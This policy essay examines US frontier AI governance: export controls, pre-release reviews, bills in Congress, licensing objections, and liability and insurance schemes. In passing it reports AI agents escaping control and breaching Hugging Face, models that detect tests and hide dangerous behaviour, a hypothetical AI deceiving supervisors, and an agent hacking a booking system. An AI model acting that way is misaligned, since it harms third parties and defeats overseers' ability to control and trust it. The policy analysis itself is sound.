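Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Export law mainly covers what leaves the country, but it can also cover sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. A company with millions of online customers can't easily check their nationality, which may be why users in the United States lost access too. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called it embarrassing that the department had to use an export law to hold the models back for a time, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026, in Hungarian).

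OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August, officials finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it.

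### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to how the administration acted.

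The administration says the reviews are voluntary, and formally they are, since no law made OpenAI wait. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the emerging rules, also describes federal policy as largely voluntary and led by industry. But two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's models away from the public, and OpenAI could expect the same if it refused. A developer that agrees under those conditions hasn't volunteered in the usual sense, even if nobody threatened it.

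The arrangement also lacks most of what makes a licence useful to the public. A developer can't look up the standard it has to meet and has no settled way to appeal a refusal. Twelve days of restricted access may have made the launch of GPT-5.6 safer, but the public can't check this or tell whether the reviewers found a danger, found none, or ran out of time.

### The bills in Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three of the main AI bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

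| | FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act, draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Developers training models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in the July text | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
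| How a model is stopped | The government can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Use inside the company | Disclosure and audits where AI helps to build new AI | The approval rule concerns release | Tests before internal use as well as release |

Only MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a full licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the administration's current practice. But requiring approval for releases would still not cover unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

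FRONTIER's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, looked for months for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws before Trahan joined him, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The news about Mythos persuaded her. The bill they introduced on 23 July would have barred states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. It also adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

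The July text still matters because House Republicans hope to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If the bill passed with the state clause intact, California could not add a new audit requirement. Under Trahan's revision, it could add one that was more protective than the federal rule. Someone would then have to decide which of two different rules protects people more, a difficulty raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

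The July text also shows how a power to block differs from a licence. It would have let the commerce secretary restrict a model that threatened imminent catastrophe, but the developer could have asked for a fast hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. The burden of proof would therefore have stayed with the government. Federal officials would have had no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so they could no longer have improvised with export law in such cases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) gives a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

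SAFE goes furthest of the three. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes civil penalties, emergency powers and a federal "floor – not a ceiling" for state rules. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research.

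SAFE's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until September 2028.

### A ban instead of a licence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities. Developers could not apply for permission to build it, even with better evidence that it was safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar describing the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control".

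Exceeding human abilities and being beyond human control are different tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped control without being superintelligent, while a far more capable model might do only what its operators wanted. A ban would still need testers to judge when a model was approaching the limit, preferably before anyone trained it. It also wouldn't cover models well below the limit that could help somebody make a known weapon. A ban could work alongside a licence for less capable models, much as governments ban some weapons and license others.

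A narrower proposal, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill's definitions cover only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to it.

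Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would license companies as well as models. Her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to have a public charter, renewable every ten years, and to get approval before releasing high-risk systems. Congress would approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detector would need a charter.

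Any of these would be hard to pass soon. Democrats are four Senate seats short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump, who can veto a bill, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, as AP reports.

### Would licences protect the incumbents?

If an application cost $20 million in tests, staff and lawyers, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20% to the cost of a newcomer's first $100 million model. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's proposals on these grounds. Freedom Bunker paraphrases him as saying that rules only companies with armies of lawyers can afford let the incumbents "close the club behind them".

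Incumbents have a motive to want a permission requirement. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that many of the companies' safety worries are genuine but that commercial considerations matter too.

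The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress doesn't fit the simplest version of this complaint, because it exempted smaller developers and required no licence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk had to be foreseeable and near-term, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The potential harm also had to exceed the level that California's law counts as a catastrophe. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

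Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. On 30 November Amodei called for independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models. The episode suggests that an incumbent may prefer weak national rules to a licence that keeps rivals out, at least when the licence would also bind the incumbent.

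A compute threshold can exempt most newcomers. Under the July text of FRONTIER, a company that trains below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have nothing to file, and above that level, obtaining chips is a bigger barrier than legal compliance. The objection has more force for open-weight models. An authority would find them the hardest to approve because nobody can recall a published model, and refusing them would remove the incumbents' cheapest competition. That would be a real loss, but the inability to recall a model is also a good reason for caution. Jayapal would limit the incumbents' power directly by forbidding a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

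### Can officials judge a frontier model?

The developers employ most of the people who understand these models and pay them far more than a government does. The July text would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, while Anthropic's stock market listing raised 810 times as much.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

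Reviewing every model would be demanding. Anthropic and Google together released seven models in the eight weeks to 18 November. If each review took 30 days, nearly four of those models would have been under review at any time, on average. Five companies releasing at that rate would keep about nine under review. An official handling nine reviews against a deadline would probably rely on the information developers submit.

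Because there are only about five developers, the institute thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. SAFE would take roughly this approach, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would use outside organisations. Those organisations might hesitate to fail a developer if it chose and paid them. Jayapal would fund the authority she proposes from charter fees, so its budget could grow with the industry it supervises.

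Officials don't need to be better at building AI than the people they supervise. FDA reviewers rarely invent drugs, but they can ask for the raw data and notice when a trial has left out the patients who did badly. A reviewer inside OpenAI could ask for the records of a failed containment drill. A harder problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested, and more staff would not solve it. A licence would therefore have to depend partly on things officials can check without relying on how the model behaves in tests, such as its internet access and the security of its weights.

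### Permission as political leverage

An official who can refuse a licence can ask for something in return for granting it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuses the Democrats, or that holds up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the think tank points out that the Defense Department had been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk" when Commerce took the company's models off the market. Observers therefore can't easily tell whether Commerce was acting on safety grounds or continuing the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

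Le Pogam says that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

This is the most serious objection to licensing. It is a weaker argument for leaving the law unchanged, because the government used its leverage in June without a licensing statute. A statute could restrict that leverage by requiring published standards and written reasons. The July text provided for federal court review and a report to Congress every six months. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and perhaps a power for Congress to override decisions.

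Courts would be of limited help, because a company with rivals a few months behind could win its case and still lose its lead. It might prefer to comply quietly and stay on good terms with officials, as OpenAI may have done over GPT-5.6. The three Commerce bills would also give the power to the Commerce Department, which acted in June and whose secretary the president can dismiss. Jayapal's plan to have Congress approve each large company would spread the power among more politicians but give each of them a chance to bargain.

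### Rivals abroad

Amodei says America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. Whether an approval process would use up that lead depends on what the process delays.

Suppose that an American company and a Chinese rival each need six months to produce a new generation of models, and that the rival is six months behind. If the American company has to wait 60 days before each release but can work on the next model meanwhile, its lead in released models falls to about four months and stays there. If it also has to wait 60 days before starting the next model, each generation takes eight months instead of six. The rival then gains two months per generation and catches up after three generations, or after two if the wait is 90 days.

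Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The calculation overstates how much progress a longer wait would lose, because people could continue the research with older models. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Even so, the objection about China applies much more strongly to a limit on training than to a limit on release.

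The US lead over China also depends on decisions about chip exports. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the Nvidia chip involved. A government worried about losing the race could block such exports before concluding that a safety review would cause too much delay.

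Being first also doesn't protect Americans from an American model that escapes. Tom's Hardware reports that in July OpenAI's models got into Australian and Canadian government systems as well as Hugging Face, so allies have their own reasons to want reviews. But an American licence can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally dangerous model a few months later. The review would then have provided only those months to patch software or prepare hospitals, which may be worthwhile but is much less than preventing the harm.

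### What approval costs in time

The wait for GPT-5.6 was 12 days. At the other extreme, the operator of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia waited nearly four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, for a licence for two new reactors. A frontier model delayed that long would be several generations out of date. Much of the harm would fall on patients and others who might have benefited from the model, and officials have a reason to overlook them. In drug regulation, for example, an official who approves a harmful drug may become notorious, but the families of people who die waiting rarely know which drug would have saved them.

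Suppose a new model would prevent one in 1,000 deaths worldwide once doctors could use it. About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying the model for a 60-day review would result in roughly 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the danger is extinction, the review makes up for this, in expected deaths, by reducing the probability of extinction by about one in 800,000. If the danger is an attack that would kill a million people, the review has to reduce the probability of the attack by a full percentage point, which is a large reduction for one review to achieve.

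Anyone who thinks extinction is a realistic possibility should therefore find a 60-day review easy to justify, provided it works. If the model detects the review and hides dangerous behavior, the delay would still lead to the same 10,000 deaths without saving anyone.

Limited access during the review would reduce the harm from delay. OpenAI let its partners use GPT-5.6 while everyone else waited, and an authority could do the same for vetted hospitals and researchers. A deadline for the review would also help, but if developers could release a model whenever officials missed the deadline, release would again be allowed by default, which licensing is meant to change. A law could instead let the limited release continue until officials finish the review.

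## Could liability and insurance do the work instead?

Under liability law, a developer can release a model without asking anyone, but it has to pay the people the model harms. If a release has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, a developer that expects to pay will treat the risk as a cost of $10 million. It will then adopt any safeguard that reduces that cost by more than the safeguard's price. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes building AI policy around this principle and using regulation to fill the gaps. Developers understand their models better than officials do, so he would let them choose the precautions and make them pay for the harm their models cause.

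### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a criminal who gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. If the developer had done all the standard tests, it would probably owe the victims nothing for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. When courts judge negligence after a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, and not to ask whether it was reasonable to train such a poorly understood model at all.

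American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. For example, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if the rubble hits a passer-by. Weil would include frontier AI among these activities. But Ryan Calo, another law professor, thinks courts are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

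Legislators could make the change instead. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group behind it, says the bill would let victims bring class actions and stop developers from using contracts to make someone else pay.

Strict liability has an advantage for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. Under a negligence rule, a company can avoid liability by taking well-established precautions. If it has to pay for the harm it causes whatever precautions it took, it also gains from inventing better ones, or from waiting until somebody else does.

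Weil was answering critics who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected harm, and its developer would earn $8 billion of the benefits. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would hold the model back, although releasing it would leave society $40 billion better off. Weil would subsidise the benefits instead of excusing the developer from paying for the harm. He also thinks that developers would often make a model safer rather than abandon it. His answer is reasonable, but officials would find the right subsidy about as hard to estimate as the risk.

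### Voluntary standards in court

Negligence law can require more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio receivers, although most other tugs had none either. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because courts can treat them as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

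OpenAI's training guidelines, for example, call for a monitor that pauses suspicious runs. If a rival without such a monitor caused serious harm, its lawyers would have to explain why it had none. The tugboat case also limits what companies can gain by promising very little, since a court may find that a whole industry was careless. But the precaution missing in that 1932 case, a radio, was cheap and known to work. No comparable precaution is yet available for a model that hides its aims.

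### The most a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. Spending $20 billion to halve the risk would spare the public $50 billion in expected harm but save the company only $5 billion, so the company would have no financial reason to do it.

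A company would pay nothing for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed the people who would sue. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*).

The largest developers could pay for much smaller disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout judged that Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a $20 billion claim, but that a typical AI startup would go bankrupt. He thought Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money, provided the claim didn't frighten its investors.

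### Damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done something much worse. If the jury thinks that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

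This works only if near misses are common enough. In the example of the trillion-dollar company, the company cannot pay for $9 trillion of the harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging an extra $9 billion for each would make up the difference, and the company could afford it. If there are only ten, each would have to cost $900 billion, and the company could not pay for the second. Even 1,000 near misses would not be enough to cover extinction. At just $1 million a life, the harm would amount to $8,000 trillion, or $8 trillion for each near miss.

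American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. A jury would also struggle to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar guess before a failure has provided evidence about the danger.

Companies might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by training a model to avoid only small, visible harms. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and would make the damages awarded depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk.

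The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Punitive damages will do little to deter developers if their victims prefer to stay on good terms with them.

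### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. Developers would then start paying for a risk when they release a model, rather than years later in court. An insurer that estimated a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss would charge at least $100 million a year, and might charge half as much if better safeguards halved the chance. A developer that couldn't afford insurance or raise enough money to cover the risk itself couldn't release the model, so the insurer would in effect decide whether to license it.

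Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, thinks insurers could correct the overconfidence of young companies and pay for safety research that benefits the whole industry. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and an insured company has less to lose from an accident. He would therefore require cover only for catastrophes, preferably from a single mutual insurer owned by the developers. The developers would have good reason to inspect each other because they would share the cost of each other's disasters.

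Private insurers could not cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, and the $10 trillion disaster would cost 500 times as much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that larger losses, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable.

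The present market is much smaller. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists specialised AI liability policies worth $25 million and $50 million. Other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies, and W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion.

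Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a discernible position on 461 of the combinations. They claimed to cover 53% of these and excluded 20%, and the rest were unclear. The 53% figure is probably too high because it relies partly on advertising. None of the products covers an insurer's combined losses if one developer's model fails thousands of the insurer's customers at once. Insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year, so a fault in a widely used model is a particularly bad risk for them.

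### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. For a large reactor, it now works in three stages:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
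3. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the government originally guaranteed a further layer of compensation. Contributions from other operators later replaced that guarantee.

Weil objects that the law makes the public bear any damage above the cap, which subsidizes risk. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout defends a similar system for frontier AI. He argues that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so victims gain if a law sets the cap well above those assets and requires the company to carry insurance.

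Trout's argument is convincing for a startup with $1 billion, but not for a company worth $1 trillion. In the earlier example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the larger company's expected payment from $10 billion to $160 million. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they don't need the threat of damages. Nobody knows how to make the most capable AI safe. Trout has also suggested that the government could insure the largest risks and charge developers premiums based on the danger. This would reduce the subsidy, but officials would need a reliable estimate of the risk to set the premiums.

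### Lawsuits and bills

The best-known American cases so far concern harm to individuals. Reason (2025) identified two suits over teenagers' suicides as tests of whether AI companies owe people a duty of care. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 and treated the chatbot app as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. In the other, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the teenager's parents argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT with more care for vulnerable users. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios.

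AI agents make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The victim might blame the user, the company that set up the agent, the cloud provider or the model's developer. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would treat a business that substantially modifies an AI system as its developer. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the bill would let a victim recover the full amount from either the business or the original developer if both contributed to the harm.

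Blackburn's draft would also allow strict liability claims against developers. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, announced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over defects, as they can with a toy car. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The SAFE AI Act draft includes civil penalties, but these normally go to the government, not the victims. In Europe, a directive due to take effect in December will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

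Other bills would protect developers. Illinois's SB 3444, filed in February, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Those harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill would remove much of the incentive to prevent the harms that worry people most, and a developer could qualify for protection with a weak safety plan.

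### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe wants criminal liability alongside damages. Existing criminal law is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because an AI agent is not a person and has no guilty mind in the legal sense. He proposes a new offence modelled on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system the company developed and deployed caused harm above a set level. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

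"Deployed" would include use inside the company, so the offence could cover an unreleased model. Prosecutors could also act when a victim doesn't want to sue, and a court could order a company to withdraw a model or reform its safety procedures. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because courts would then convict careful companies along with careless ones.

Slabe's offence would put the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence. But a fine, like damages, can't take more than the company has. The threat of prison for executives would not have that limit, though the offence applies to the company.

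### Harms that need prevention

Liability works for harms that a victim can trace to a model and that a company can pay for. The harms from bad medical advice and most scams are small enough for a company to pay for, and common enough for insurers to learn what they cost. With strict liability and compulsory insurance, liability could also cover a cyberattack that did a few billion dollars of damage. Even then, money is a poor remedy for a death, and, as Nozick pointed out, people would live in fear of some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated.

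Some smaller harms are too indirect for a lawsuit. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, a rival learns from it, and the leading developer responds by rushing out a dangerous model. Weil doubts that people harmed by that model could successfully sue the first company. He also thinks nobody could sue over the general effects of AI misinformation on an election. Victims abroad may win in their own courts but be unable to collect from a developer with no assets there, unless their country and the developer's agree to enforce each other's judgments.

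The case for prevention is strongest for disasters that would cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Near-miss damages might prevent some of these disasters, but only if a dangerous model is likely to cause smaller harms first. Weil himself says that if such early harms turn out to be rare, the public may also need an approval system like the FDA's.
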